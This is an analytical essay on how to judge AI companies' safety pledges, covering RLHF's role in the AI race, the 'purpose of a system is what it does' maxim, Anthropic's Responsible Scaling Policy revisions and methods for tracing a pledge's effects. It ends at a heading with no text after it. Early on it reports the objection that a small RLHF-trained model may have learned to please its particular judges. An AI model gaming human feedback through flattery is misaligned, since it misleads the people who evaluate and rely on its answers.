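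Part of the dispute concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Paul Christiano, Amodei and others published an early version in 2017 as safety research. RLHF later helped turn language models into usable products, including ChatGPT, which drew billions of dollars into the field. Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect without RLHF if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good dialogue. Against this, Ngo cites an OpenAI experiment in which people preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of a model over a hundred times larger that had learned only from examples. He also reports the objection that the small model may have learned to please those particular judges.

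The usual defence is that someone else would soon have done the same work, and there is evidence on both sides. Google had invented the transformer, the design behind these models, but fully committed to large language models only after ChatGPT appeared. The journalist Karen Hao concluded that only OpenAI could have started the race. Ngo disagrees, because computing power was getting cheaper and others would have entered as a result. The critics' estimates of how many years the world lost because of the safety researchers are guesses.

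Ngo also answers this defence by pointing out that the people most likely to do the work instead were researchers at the other leading companies, who also said they were motivated by safety and argued that someone else would do it. If three people push a car that needs only two, each can truthfully say that the car would have moved without them, but together they moved it. Someone who assesses the companies one at a time could likewise conclude that none of them made a difference, even if their combined effect was very large.

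### Whether results reveal a purpose

Some critics go further and treat the acceleration as evidence of AI companies' purpose. Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who worked in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves, provided a famous maxim for this kind of argument, "the purpose of a system is what it does." Harish (2022), in *A Constructivist's View of POSIWID*, quotes his reasoning that there is no point in claiming a purpose that the system "consistently fails" to achieve. Beer repeated the maxim in a lecture at the University of Valladolid, published as *What is cybernetics?* (2002), and recommended it as a better starting point than assumptions about anyone's good intentions.

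Beer thought that observers attribute purposes to systems. One of his examples was a car company that moved spare parts between repair shops. For the company this may have been a way to tie up less money in stock, but for Beer, waiting for his car, it was a system for not supplying spare parts.

People use the maxim in two ways. An engineer may mean only that we should study what a system does and ignore the claims in its manual. A political critic often means that a persistent bad result is evidence that the people in charge want it. The first claim is hard to dispute, but the second needs a further argument about motives.

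The blogger Scott Alexander attacked the maxim in 2025, mainly because of that second use. *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (Alexander, 2025) discusses a hospital that cures two-thirds of its cancer patients. The idea that the hospital is trying to cure everyone and often fails predicts its behaviour better than the idea that its purpose is to cure exactly two-thirds. Its managers would adopt a cheap and easy way of curing more people, but would reject a plan to bring a rising cure rate back down. Likewise, New York's buses emit carbon dioxide, but nobody runs them for that purpose.

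Alexander also points out that people may be looking at the wrong system. A government's housing bureau may make homes slightly cheaper than they would otherwise be, while other parts of government and the market push prices up much more. Someone who saw only the rising prices would wrongly conclude that the bureau exists to make housing expensive. An AI company's safety team could be in the same position if it makes each model somewhat safer while competition makes the whole industry more dangerous.

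Aashish Reddy's *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does* defends a limited version of the maxim. Reddy agrees that it works badly for the hospital, because curing cancer is hard even for a well-run hospital. He thinks it works better where an organisation's incentives produce the result, as in a civil service that says it wants rapid change but rewards caution. He argues that people have goals, which may conflict, while a system has a purpose that observers can infer from how it is built and what it reliably produces. Alexander replies that "purpose" and "goal" mean the same thing, and that one can just say the civil service's incentives defeat its purpose.

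They disagree about a word, but Reddy's distinction is useful for judging AI companies. If a company's safety tests fail because nobody knows how to measure a danger, we can infer little from the failure about what its managers want. If the company rewards staff for meeting launch dates but not for delaying an unsafe model, rushed tests are a predictable result of choices that managers could change.

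One of Alexander's readers, Leah Libresco Sargeant, suggested asking whether a system would happily switch to doing the good without the bad, a test based on the Catholic principle of double effect. An organisation may have no single answer to this test. Amodei would presumably accept influence over rivals without the acceleration, since he treats the acceleration as a drawback, but an investor who wants the company to lead the market might not. Alexander raises the same difficulty about a charity whose donors would gladly pay its chief executive less, though the chief executive would object.

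### The act, the decision and the next promise

Critics and defenders often argue about different questions: whether the act was good, whether the decision was reasonable given what people knew at the time, and whether anyone should trust the company next time. An assessor can answer yes to any of these and no to the others.

In the late 2010s, some researchers argued that language models were a safer route to advanced AI than systems trained by trial and error in simulated worlds. If building language models sped up a dangerous technology, it was a bad act, even if the decision was reasonable at the time. Ngo accepts that the argument may have been sound when it was made, but he thinks the researchers were more likely justifying what they already wanted to do, because researchers at all three companies later added RLHF, which is itself a form of trial-and-error training.

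RSP 3.0 also gets different answers. Its effects were unknown when Anthropic adopted it. Williams and Freund defended the decision by comparing three options if the company could not build adequate safeguards in time:

- It could keep the pledge and pause, but fall behind and, in its own view, lose its ability to do safety research.
- It could keep the pledge and use the escape clause, but then it would have a reason to argue that its model added little risk even if it added a lot.
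- It could drop the pledge, explain why, and publish more about the risks.

They preferred dropping the pause commitment because they thought it was better to be honest about the constraints than to keep a commitment the company would not follow. But they also understood why some people had lost trust. Anthropic had given the impression that the commitment was binding and had not corrected people who believed it was.

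Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust* (2026) that Anthropic abandoned its promise not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous, arguing that, given the competition, following it blindly would not make the world safer. That may be correct, but a promise is useful to other people mainly when the company would prefer to do something else. If a company keeps its promises only when it expects good results, outsiders have to rely on its forecasts.

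Ngo says he can't reliably work out whether speeding up AI was bad for the world, but he is confident that people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals can't be trusted with great power. That judgment depends on a pattern across many decisions, so a single lucky or unlucky result wouldn't settle whether someone can be trusted.

### Where the approaches disagree

Judging a company by consequences, unlike checking whether it kept its promises, requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and people can choose a comparison that suits them. Ngo gives the example of the "overhang" argument for building stronger models sooner. According to this argument, if developers hold back while computer chips keep improving, someone will later combine all that computing power with better methods and AI will advance dangerously fast. Progress now would make later progress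 more gradual. Ngo objects that safety researchers have used such arguments to justify speeding up almost every ingredient of AI. He adds that one can always imagine a past that would have led to something worse, so in a sense nothing can refute the claim.

Anyone judging a company by consequences may also have to wait years, and the answer can change in the meantime. Many companies modelled their frameworks on the RSP, which counted in Anthropic's favour in its review. Williams and Freund fear that some of these companies will now follow Anthropic in weakening their commitments. If they do, an observer in 2028 may think much less of the RSP's influence than an observer in 2024 did, even though Anthropic's decision in 2023 hasn't changed.

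Luck is another reason that judging by results and judging by promises can lead to different verdicts. Suppose two companies skip the same promised test, and one company's model turns out to be harmless while the other's helps a criminal shut down a hospital's computers. Someone who looks only at results will condemn the second company and excuse the first, although both took the same risk, whereas someone checking promises will treat them alike. An assessor of consequences can also treat them alike by judging the expected result instead of the actual one, but must then estimate the risk at the time the companies skipped the test.

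People who agree to judge by consequences can still disagree about which effects to count. Amodei's standard covers the overall risk from AI, which should include any danger from a faster race, but a review of a single policy can easily leave that out. Assessors also tend to overlook what a company chose not to do. Ngo credits Anthropic for not releasing Claude before ChatGPT, but nobody can observe the race that an earlier release might have started. In a comment on Ngo's essay, a researcher recalls that in early 2023 his group thought of several ways to make language models more capable and chose not to pursue them. The group got almost no credit for this and had trouble raising money and keeping staff.

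Ngo wants people who make such decisions to say in advance which beliefs the decisions depend on, and to admit it when those beliefs prove false. He argues that if Amodei had publicly discussed an intention not to advance the frontier, employees and outsiders could have responded when Anthropic began to advance it. Anthropic came close in 2023, when it wrote that it did not want to accelerate progress, but it didn't say what would count as accelerating it.

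## How an effect can be traced to a pledge or reform

To show that a pledge changed how AI companies behave, an observer needs dated records from before and after it, and a way to estimate what the companies would have done without it. People who evaluate government programmes and charities have worked on the second problem for decades. Three of their methods are useful here, although none of them works as well as usual with so few companies. *Difference-in-differences* compares the change in a group that took part with the change in a group that did not. *Process tracing* is a search within a single case for evidence of the steps between a cause and an outcome. *Contribution analysis* checks a programme's whole theory of change against the evidence and against other explanations. (Event studies, which look for jumps in share prices after an announcement, only measure how investors react.)

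### Keeping the records

The simplest technique is to compare a policy with its earlier versions. An observer collects every dated version, runs a program that marks the changed lines, and notes whether each change makes the commitment stronger, weaker or neither. If the company has deleted its old versions, the Internet Archive may have saved copies. If copies saved on 3 March and 20 April differ, for example, the company changed the text between those dates. That may be precise enough to tell whether it did so before or after a rival's announcement.

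The observer also has to follow the right document. Gallagher reports that shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate and much thinner Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Someone who compared only versions of the RSP would miss this framework, which is the policy the state can enforce.

Other records show more of what companies do, but they all have gaps:

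- Release dates and safety reports: an observer can list each model's launch beside the date of its safety report, and count the late and missing ones. But the company decides what counts as a new model, as in Google's dispute over Deep Think.
- Staffing: job advertisements, staff profiles and resignations give a rough idea of a safety team's size. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to rebuild its "lost safety team capacity". People who leave such a team may still do similar work elsewhere in the company, though.
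- Lobbying filings: companies register formal positions on bills. In *AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025* (2025), the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman lists their positions on SB 1047, a failed Californian safety bill from 2024. Google registered "Oppose Unless Amended", Meta "Concerns", and Anthropic "Support If Amended" before becoming neutral on the final version. But trade groups also lobby for these companies, and Stein-Perlman suspects that the companies oppose regulation more strongly in private.
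- Court papers: lawsuits can bring out internal emails and sworn testimony that no company would publish voluntarily. The lawyers on each side choose what to quote, so a striking email may be unrepresentative.
- Insiders' accounts: Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first RSP, described "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models were below its thresholds, though he did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result. Outsiders could hardly have observed this, but like Anthropic's own review of the policy, his account also helped to justify loosening it.

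### Who keeps the trackers

Several people and organisations collect these records in public trackers. Stein-Perlman launched one of the first, AI Lab Watch, in 2024. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch* he described it as unfunded, unaffiliated and the work of one person. The site had a scorecard of what companies should do for safety and what they were doing, with separate pages on their commitments and their lobbying. The site's announcement of the commitments page included a promise to keep it up to date, but Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025. It is still useful for the period before that, but readers can't infer anything about a company from a missing entry for 2026.

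The Midas Project, a nonprofit founded in early 2024 that relies heavily on volunteers, runs two trackers. Its Watchtower dashboard records changes to companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them, and its staff were adding cases in spring 2026. Its Seoul Tracker assesses how far the sixteen original signatories of the Seoul commitments have kept their promises in five areas. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, mentions a Seoul commitment tracker in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), so this kind of checking can reach officials who would never do it themselves. But in March 2026 the Midas Project was still telling visitors to its home page that the deadline for the commitments "has now arrived", thirteen months after it had passed, so readers should check the date of each entry before relying on it.

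The Midas Project also compiled the OpenAI Files, a collection of reports and insiders' accounts about OpenAI's governance and leadership. Its compilers were looking for concerns, so the collection is more useful for finding evidence of a problem than for judging how common the problem is.

| Source | What it covers | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| AI Lab Watch | Safety scorecard, commitments, lobbying | Ended September 2025 |
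| Watchtower (Midas Project) | Changes to policies and apparent violations | Active in spring 2026 |
| Seoul Tracker (Midas Project) | Sixteen companies' progress on the Seoul commitments | Unclear |
| METR's comparison of frameworks | Twelve companies' published frameworks | Version of December 2025 |
| SaferAI's ratings | Quality of published frameworks | Updated July 2026 |
| AI Safety Index | Grades for whole companies | About twice a year, most recently July 2026 |

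### Comparing companies that pledged with companies that did not

In difference-in-differences, a researcher measures an outcome in two groups, before and after an event that should have affected only one of them. The change in the unaffected group is the estimate of what would have happened anyway. For a safety pledge, the outcome could be the share of model releases that come with a full safety report. If $A$ stands for the companies that adopted the pledge, $N$ for those that did not, and $Y$ for that share, then

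$$\text{estimated effect}=(Y_{A,\text{after}}-Y_{A,\text{before}})-(Y_{N,\text{after}}-Y_{N,\text{before}}).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of releases with full safety reports rises from 40% to 80% among adopters and from 30% to 50% among other companies. The estimated effect is $(80-40)-(50-30)=20$ percentage points.

This is better than comparing 80% with 50%, because the adopters already published more reports before the pledge. But the estimate is right only if the adopters' share would have risen as much as the others' did without the pledge, and if the pledge didn't affect the others.

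The first assumption is doubtful because companies choose whether to make a pledge. A company that has just hired a large testing team may sign because it already expects to publish more reports. Researchers usually check whether companies that pledged and companies that didn't were following similar trends for several years before the pledge, but few AI companies had released enough models before 2023 to allow this check.

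A race to the top, in which other companies copy the adopters, would violate the second assumption. Suppose that 10 of the 20 points by which the others improved came from copying. Without the pledge, they would have improved by only 10 points. If the adopters would also have improved by 10 points without it, the pledge accounts for 30 of their 40 points. A researcher using the formula would still report 20, because it subtracts the 10 points from copying as if they would have occurred without the pledge.

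The error is larger when counted in safety reports. If the adopters release 20 models after the pledge and the others release 30, the pledge produces six extra reports from the adopters and three from the others, nine in all. A researcher who applied the 20-point estimate to the adopters' 20 models would find only four extra reports.

The more the others copy the adopters, the more this method underestimates the effect. If they had matched the adopters' whole gain, both groups would have improved by 40 points and the estimate would be zero. The method therefore misses a race to the top when that race is most successful. It can also overestimate the effect. If the others relaxed because their customers assumed the whole industry had become safer, and their share stayed at 30%, the estimate would be 40 points, although the true effect on adopters was still 30.

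If copying is the only likely spillover, the researcher can at least report a range. In this example, the effect on adopters is 20 points if the non-adopters copied nothing, and 40 points if copying explains all of their improvement.

A researcher could also compare the adopters with companies that were unlikely to copy them, perhaps because they work in a different country. Such companies usually differ in other ways too. The Future of Life Institute warns that Chinese companies, for instance, face binding AI rules at home and are less expected to publish their practices. A researcher could instead look only at the adopters and compare how they handle risks that the pledge covers with how they handle risks that it does not. If reports on biological weapons tests improved much more than reports on privacy, the pledge might be the reason, unless the company moved staff from one subject to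 the other.

The small number of AI companies limits how confident anyone can be that a pledge caused an improvement. Suppose one of seven companies makes a pledge. A researcher can calculate the effect for that company, then repeat the calculation for each of the other six as if it had made the pledge. Even if the real adopter shows the largest improvement, the chance of that happening by luck is 14%. Social scientists usually want this figure to be below 5%, so no improvement, however large, could meet their standard. With three adopters out of seven, there are 35 possible groups of three, and the lowest achievable figure is about 3%.

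The effect of a popular pledge is hard to trace because few companies are left outside it to compare with those that signed. According to METR, four more companies have joined the Seoul commitments since the original sixteen signed.

### Following the steps inside one company

Process tracing needs no comparison group. The researcher writes down the steps that should lead from the pledge to the outcome, lists rival explanations, works out what evidence each would leave, and looks for it. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera sorted such evidence by how much it can prove, and two of his tests are particularly useful here.

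A *hoop test* checks for evidence that must be present if the claim is true. If a pledge made a company delay a launch, the company must have made the pledge before it decided on the delay. A claim that fails this test is almost certainly false, but one that passes could easily be false too.

A *smoking-gun test* looks for evidence that would be hard to explain if the claim were false. For example, an email in which the head of engineering moves a launch from May to July because the filters required by the pledge are not ready would almost prove that the pledge delayed the launch. Failing to find such an email would be only weak evidence against the claim, because companies rarely publish internal emails.

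Bayes' rule shows how different the two tests are. The table uses invented numbers and assumes an observer who initially gives the claim a 50% chance of being true.

| | Hoop test | Smoking-gun test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding the evidence if the claim is true | 95% | 20% |
| Chance of finding it if the claim is false | 60% | 1% |
| Belief in the claim after finding it | 61% | 95% |
| Belief in the claim after not finding it | 11% | 45% |

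The 61%, for example, is $95/(95+60)$. The last row assumes that the observer could search properly. An outsider who cannot see a company's emails has not run the smoking-gun test and should stay at 50%.

### Whether ratings change companies

In this way, outsiders can test the claim that publishing safety ratings makes companies safer. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) graded six companies, and the institute has since published three more editions. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios in July 2026 that the survey it sends to companies was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He said that more than half the companies had answered the latest survey, after little or no interest at first, and that this showed they care.

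Participation in the index's survey can serve as a rough hoop test, since a rating can hardly change a company whose managers ignore it. In summer 2025, three of seven companies answered: OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). That winter, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also answered, bringing the total to five of eight, according to the Future of Life Institute. In summer 2026 it was five of nine, because Meta answered for the first time but xAI stopped. So the leading companies give the index some attention, although participation has not grown since the winter.

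Passing this test proves little, because the institute gives companies credit for answering its survey. In December 2025 it listed ways for each company to improve its future scores "with relatively modest effort", and its list for Meta included completing the survey. Meta did so in the next edition, and its grade for information sharing rose from D- to D+. This is decent evidence that the index influenced Meta's decision to complete the survey, but it doesn't show whether Meta changed how it tests or releases models.

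Tegmark's remark about internal discussions is closer to a smoking gun, but still far from one. Minutes showing that managers postponed a release because of a bad grade would be a smoking gun, since they would be very hard to explain if ratings had no effect. But Tegmark has an interest in the index being influential, and he named no company or decision in the published interview. Managers may also have discussed only how to answer the survey. He could easily have made the same remark if the ratings had changed nothing important.

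The grades are not much help in tracing an effect to a pledge or reform either. Anthropic scored 2.64, 2.67 and 2.66 in the three latest editions, where an A is worth 4.0. Meta rose from 1.10 to 1.32 between the last two. DeepSeek rose from 0.37 to 1.02 and then fell to 0.47 within a year, without answering the survey in any of those editions. The institute changed some reviewers and indicators between editions, so a rise as small as Meta's could have come from those changes.

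In the best-documented case of an assessor changing a company's policy, SaferAI helped write G42's framework. But it did so by advising the company rather than by publishing a rating. On this evidence, ratings have probably made some companies disclose more, but nobody has shown that they changed a release decision.

### Weighing several causes together

John Mayne, an evaluator who had worked in Canada's national audit office, developed contribution analysis for programmes that are only one of several possible causes of a change. The evaluator tries to establish whether the programme made a difference, without necessarily putting a number on it. Mayne's method has six steps:

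1. State the change to be explained and the contribution that the programme may have made.
2. Write out the theory of change, including the assumptions behind each link and the other possible causes.
3. Gather the existing evidence on each link.
4. Put together an account of how the programme contributed, and identify the weakest parts.
5. Look for more evidence on those parts.
6. Revise the account, or give it up.

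For example, in July 2025 the Future of Life Institute recommended that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta publish their whistleblowing policies in full. Only OpenAI had done so, after the press revealed terms that severely restricted what its staff could say about the company. The theory of change would be that managers see the unfavourable comparison and publish their company's policy, staff learn how to report a danger safely, and more of them do so.

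The evidence supports the early links fairly well. The Future of Life Institute reported that by December, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had shared details of their policies, and Anthropic had promised to release a public version soon. Both companies had also answered the institute's survey for the first time, and the survey includes many questions on whistleblowing.

But the institute was not the only possible cause. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and the law protects employees who report catastrophic risks, so the companies' lawyers had reason to review the same policies that autumn. The bad publicity over OpenAI's terms may also have worried other companies. The survey probably helped bring out the details, since it asked for them, but Anthropic might have promised a public version even without the survey.

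The last link, from a written policy to what staff and managers do, is the weakest. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable marks for quality, but wrote that Meta undermined it by enforcing an agreement not to criticise the company and by suppressing dissent in other ways. Employees who see this may keep quiet whatever the policy says. A proper test of the link would need data that companies rarely publish, namely how many concerns staff raised before and after a policy appeared and what managers did about them.

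The main danger of contribution analysis is that a clever evaluator can construct a plausible story for almost any outcome. The evaluator can say that a pledge started a race to the top if rivals copy it, that it reassured lawmakers if rivals don't, and that its effects will come later if lawmakers do nothing either.

### Writing down the test in advance

Evaluators can limit this by writing down what would count as success or failure before they know the result. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would easily discard policies like the RSP "once they become inconvenient". Nineteen months later, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Their view is more credible because they could not have fitted it to the outcome. Still, they set no date and did not define "inconvenient", so nobody could have proved them wrong at any point.

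A more useful prediction would be specific enough to be proved wrong. For example, an observer could write that the outside audits six companies agreed to in the White House Accord will count as a success if, by the end of 2027, at least one company has delayed a model's release by at least a month to fix a fault that an auditor found. The audits would count as a failure if auditors report serious faults and the companies release the models anyway. If no auditor publishes anything, the observer can't tell whether the audits worked, and should say so rather than assume the models were fine.

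Some announcements are too vague to test this way. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause development of the most capable models, on condition that well-resourced companies in several countries stop too. The Future of Life Institute complains that they left open what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the conditions for a pause have been met. AI Lab Watch had earlier suggested that a company making a conditional commitment should explain how it could get the necessary assurance from its rivals. Outsiders could then check, for example, whether the company had ever asked for it.

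### What can mislead all of these methods

Most of the evidence comes from the companies. The Future of Life Institute has to assume the companies' official reports are truthful, because it cannot verify them. In 2026 it began asking companies about their financial and governance ties to the outside experts who test their models, which should help readers judge some of the claims.

Even truthful reports can make a pledge or reform seem to have an effect it didn't have. Imagine a company that runs ten safety tests on every model, and publishes the results of three before it signs a transparency pledge and nine afterwards. An observer who counts published tests will think the company has tripled its testing. The company has become more open, which may be valuable, but it tests its models no more than before.

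Companies can also tailor their documents to a scorecard. Once an assessor publishes its criteria, a policy team can add a paragraph for each one without changing how anyone else in the company works. Assessors can make this harder by checking things that a policy team cannot rewrite, such as whether a released model's filters can be bypassed. If trackers publicise every broken promise, companies may learn to make vaguer promises, which would make it harder to hold them to account.

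Slow effects are the hardest to trace. Anthropic has revised its RSP so often that, if a rival adopts a similar safeguard years later, it may be impossible to tell which version, if any, influenced the rival. The tracker AI Lab Watch stopped after less than two years, too early to catch slower effects. An observer can look for early signs, such as a rival copying a paragraph, but the rival may delete that paragraph a year later.

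### A checklist for a new announcement

An outsider without special access could do the following.

1. On the first day, save the announcement and the company's existing policies. Check whether the company had already promised the same thing.
2. Write one sentence that names who should act differently, how, and by when. If the announcement is too vague for that, record what is missing.
3. Note the starting point for the company and its rivals: the safety reports for their last few releases, the size of their safety teams, and their registered positions on current bills.
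4. List other events that could produce the same change, such as a new law, a lawsuit, bad publicity or a plan that the company announced earlier.
5. Decide which companies to use for comparison, and how they might copy the pledge or relax because of it.
6. Choose one piece of evidence that must exist if the pledge works and one that would be hard to explain if it doesn't. Note where each would turn up, and whether an outsider could see it.
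7. Set a date, write down which results would count as success, failure or no answer, and publish this or send it to someone who disagrees.
8. For each piece of evidence, note who supplied it and what they stand to gain. Find at least one record that the company did not write.
9. On the chosen date, estimate the effect twice, first assuming that the other companies copied nothing and then assuming that copying explains all of their improvement. If the two answers lead to different verdicts on the pledge, look for evidence of who copied whom before choosing one.

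## Do pledges hold when keeping them becomes costly?

AI companies began making detailed safety pledges only in 2023, so few of those pledges have become costly to keep. Companies in other industries have made voluntary promises for decades, and researchers have studied what happened to those promises.

### Promises in other industries

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. The American chemical industry's trade association later responded with Responsible Care, a programme whose members had to adopt codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for accidents. During the programme's first decade, the association did not expel any company for ignoring the codes.

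*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program of environmental and safety codes, with other chemical companies. It used the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government, covering about 1,500 companies and 3,600 factories from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox estimated how much pollution was normal for a factory of a given size and type, then tracked whether each factory got better or worse relative to that. Members improved more slowly than non-members. Some non-members may have copied the codes, which would hide part of the program's benefit, but King and Lenox concluded that an industry has trouble regulating itself without explicit penalties.

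In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to finding and reporting their own violations. The sites that made this commitment were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and if they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment. Sites with a history of breaking the rules were less likely to follow through. This suggests that voluntary promises work best alongside inspections and are least effective at the companies that most need to improve.

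Companies can also stop reporting on a pledge without saying whether they kept it. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) followed 1,041 companies that had set targets for cutting their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. About 60% met their targets and 9% missed them. The other 31% stopped reporting on their targets without stating an outcome. The press covered only a handful of the misses. Counting only the admitted failures would leave out more than three-quarters of the companies that did not show they had met their targets.

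AI companies face little of the inspection that helped pledges hold in Short and Toffel's study, but the public watches their pledges more closely than most emissions targets. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, the mainstream press mostly reported it as a retreat from the company's core safety promise.

### What the RSP changed inside Anthropic

Before that, the RSP had lasted more than two years. Its main achievement was a set of stronger safeguards against misuse, which Anthropic activated in May 2025. Holden Karnofsky gives the most detailed account of how this happened. He developed the idea of such policies with METR in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and led the work on version 3.0. He had argued for that change for about a year, so he had less reason to exaggerate the old policy's benefits than its faults.

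Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's models would not have become as hard to misuse for weapons without something very much like the RSP. Researchers prioritized the filters largely because of the policy, but he thought much of its value came from getting departments with other priorities to cooperate. Engineers had to build the filters into the product and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions were blocked, decide who could have an exemption, and make sure partners selling the models elsewhere ran the same filters. Everyone knew the company had publicly committed to the goal, and one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, followed the decisions that affected it.

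A published report on the safeguards had a similar effect. When someone proposed changing the filters, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update. Weakening the filters was still allowed, but it became awkward. Karnofsky was unsure, though, whether this one goal deserved all the effort Anthropic put into it.

Karnofsky was less positive about the effect of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on security. The RSP made the company invest more in protecting its model weights, especially by limiting how much data could leave its systems, which makes files as large as the weights hard to steal. He worried that this focus drew attention away from many duller improvements that would have protected the company more broadly. Staff also disagreed about what the security standard required. Some thought it meant stopping even skilled employees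 with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available.

Anthropic changed the standard on 14 May 2025, the month it activated the safeguards. It excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats it had to protect against, where previously it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The company reasoned that a weapons threat at this level would come from large numbers of people getting past the filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risk. That may be correct, but Anthropic relaxed the requirement just before it had to meet it.

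The next level of safeguards would have required far greater sacrifices. Anthropic's leaders thought its models could well reach the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed attackers by then without stopping development of new models, possibly for years, or restricting them so heavily that the effect was similar. People no longer worked urgently toward the goal because nobody knew how to reach it.

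The burden of crossing one of these thresholds also created the "enormous amount of pressure" that Karnofsky felt when the company assessed its models. That pressure extended to judgments about whether the safeguards were on track.

The published record fits Karnofsky's description of the pressure. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold based on fully automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its safety policy removed the threshold. Claude Opus 4.6 can't have been the original reason for the rewrite, because Karnofsky had begun pushing for it in February 2025. But Anthropic dropped the threshold when it could barely show that its models were still below it.

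Karnofsky concluded that a public goal is most useful when it is ambitious but achievable. The filters met that description, while security against the most capable states did not. If he is right, outsiders should expect pledges to work when they are moderately demanding, requiring something a company would not do anyway but can still manage.

### How the escape clause changed

Williams and Freund point out that the first RSP let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The policy's example was a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that they were about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help prevent.

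Version 2.0, in October 2024, made the clause much easier to use. It said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, and this posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then add little to the danger. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

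Version 3.0 doesn't need such a clause, because Anthropic no longer promises the safeguards that the clause would have let it relax. The old policy set strict requirements that the company could lower if its rivals were careless, whereas now it starts with weaker requirements and will raise them if its rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead.

The main changes in version 3.0 were these:

- Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. It moved protection against state-level theft of its weights into a set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the list of risks, along with a reference to cyber operations, which it had only been assessing as a possible category.
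- It kept its ASL-3 protections, the Responsible Scaling Officer, a channel for staff to report violations, and a roughly annual outside review of whether it follows its own procedures.
- It added a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but non-binding goals. It also added Risk Reports, due every three to six months, which assess the overall danger from its models and explain why it is going ahead. They cover some models that it uses only internally.

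Anthropic still promises to delay its models in two situations. The first is when it has a model that could greatly speed up AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It must then be at least as careful as they are. Both conditions depend on knowing what is happening inside rival companies, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether they apply.

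By 2 April, Anthropic had met two of the Roadmap's goals. It had started several unusually ambitious security research projects and written an internal report on how different rules for keeping data could improve its safeguards. Starting a project is much easier than making it work, so these early results show little about whether the Roadmap can replace the old pressure. Anthropic did replace the first goal with more detailed ones for the projects.

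### A broken promise or an honest withdrawal

Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises that others had relied on, which made it harder for companies and governments to trust each other in future. He doesn't think Anthropic should have kept to the old policy just because it had promised to. A company can be right to break a promise and still owe something for breaking it, or for making a promise it was always going to break. He credits Anthropic for announcing the change early instead of quietly rewriting the policy just before a release.

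Karnofsky had defended the change on the day Anthropic released version 3.0. He wrote that he had never meant the RSP to make one company stop while others carried on. The policy had always allowed for revisions, and Anthropic had always said it would change. He accepted that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. But he thought keeping the commitment would have continued to distort the company's plans and its assessment of risk.

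Karnofsky also rejected the idea of waiting until Anthropic needed the escape clause. Some people hoped that using it would alarm the public and lead to regulation. He expected that nobody would do anything, and that other companies would learn they could drop such promises as soon as they became inconvenient.

Williams and Freund mostly accept his reasoning but think that losing the pause commitment probably reduces outside pressure on Anthropic. While the commitment was in force, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps a response from regulators. If Anthropic now calls the danger unacceptably high in a Risk Report and defends going ahead, it will probably not face the same reaction. Williams and Freund also think Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on its rivals, such as minimum staffing or investment for its safety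 goals.

The texts support Mowshowitz on what Anthropic had promised. Karnofsky describes the pause commitments as "implied", but Anthropic wrote in its 2024 summary of version 2.0 that it was maintaining its "commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. It later withdrew that commitment using its general right to revise the policy, not the escape clause. The clause did not yet apply, since Anthropic acknowledged in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful companies went ahead, "has not yet arisen".

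Whether the withdrawal did harm depends on whether Anthropic would have kept its promise to pause. If so, the world lost a real constraint. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic would probably have found a reason to continue, in which case the world lost mainly a false sense of security. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that he did not believe any leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of this sort of policy.

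### The slowdowns of August to November 2026

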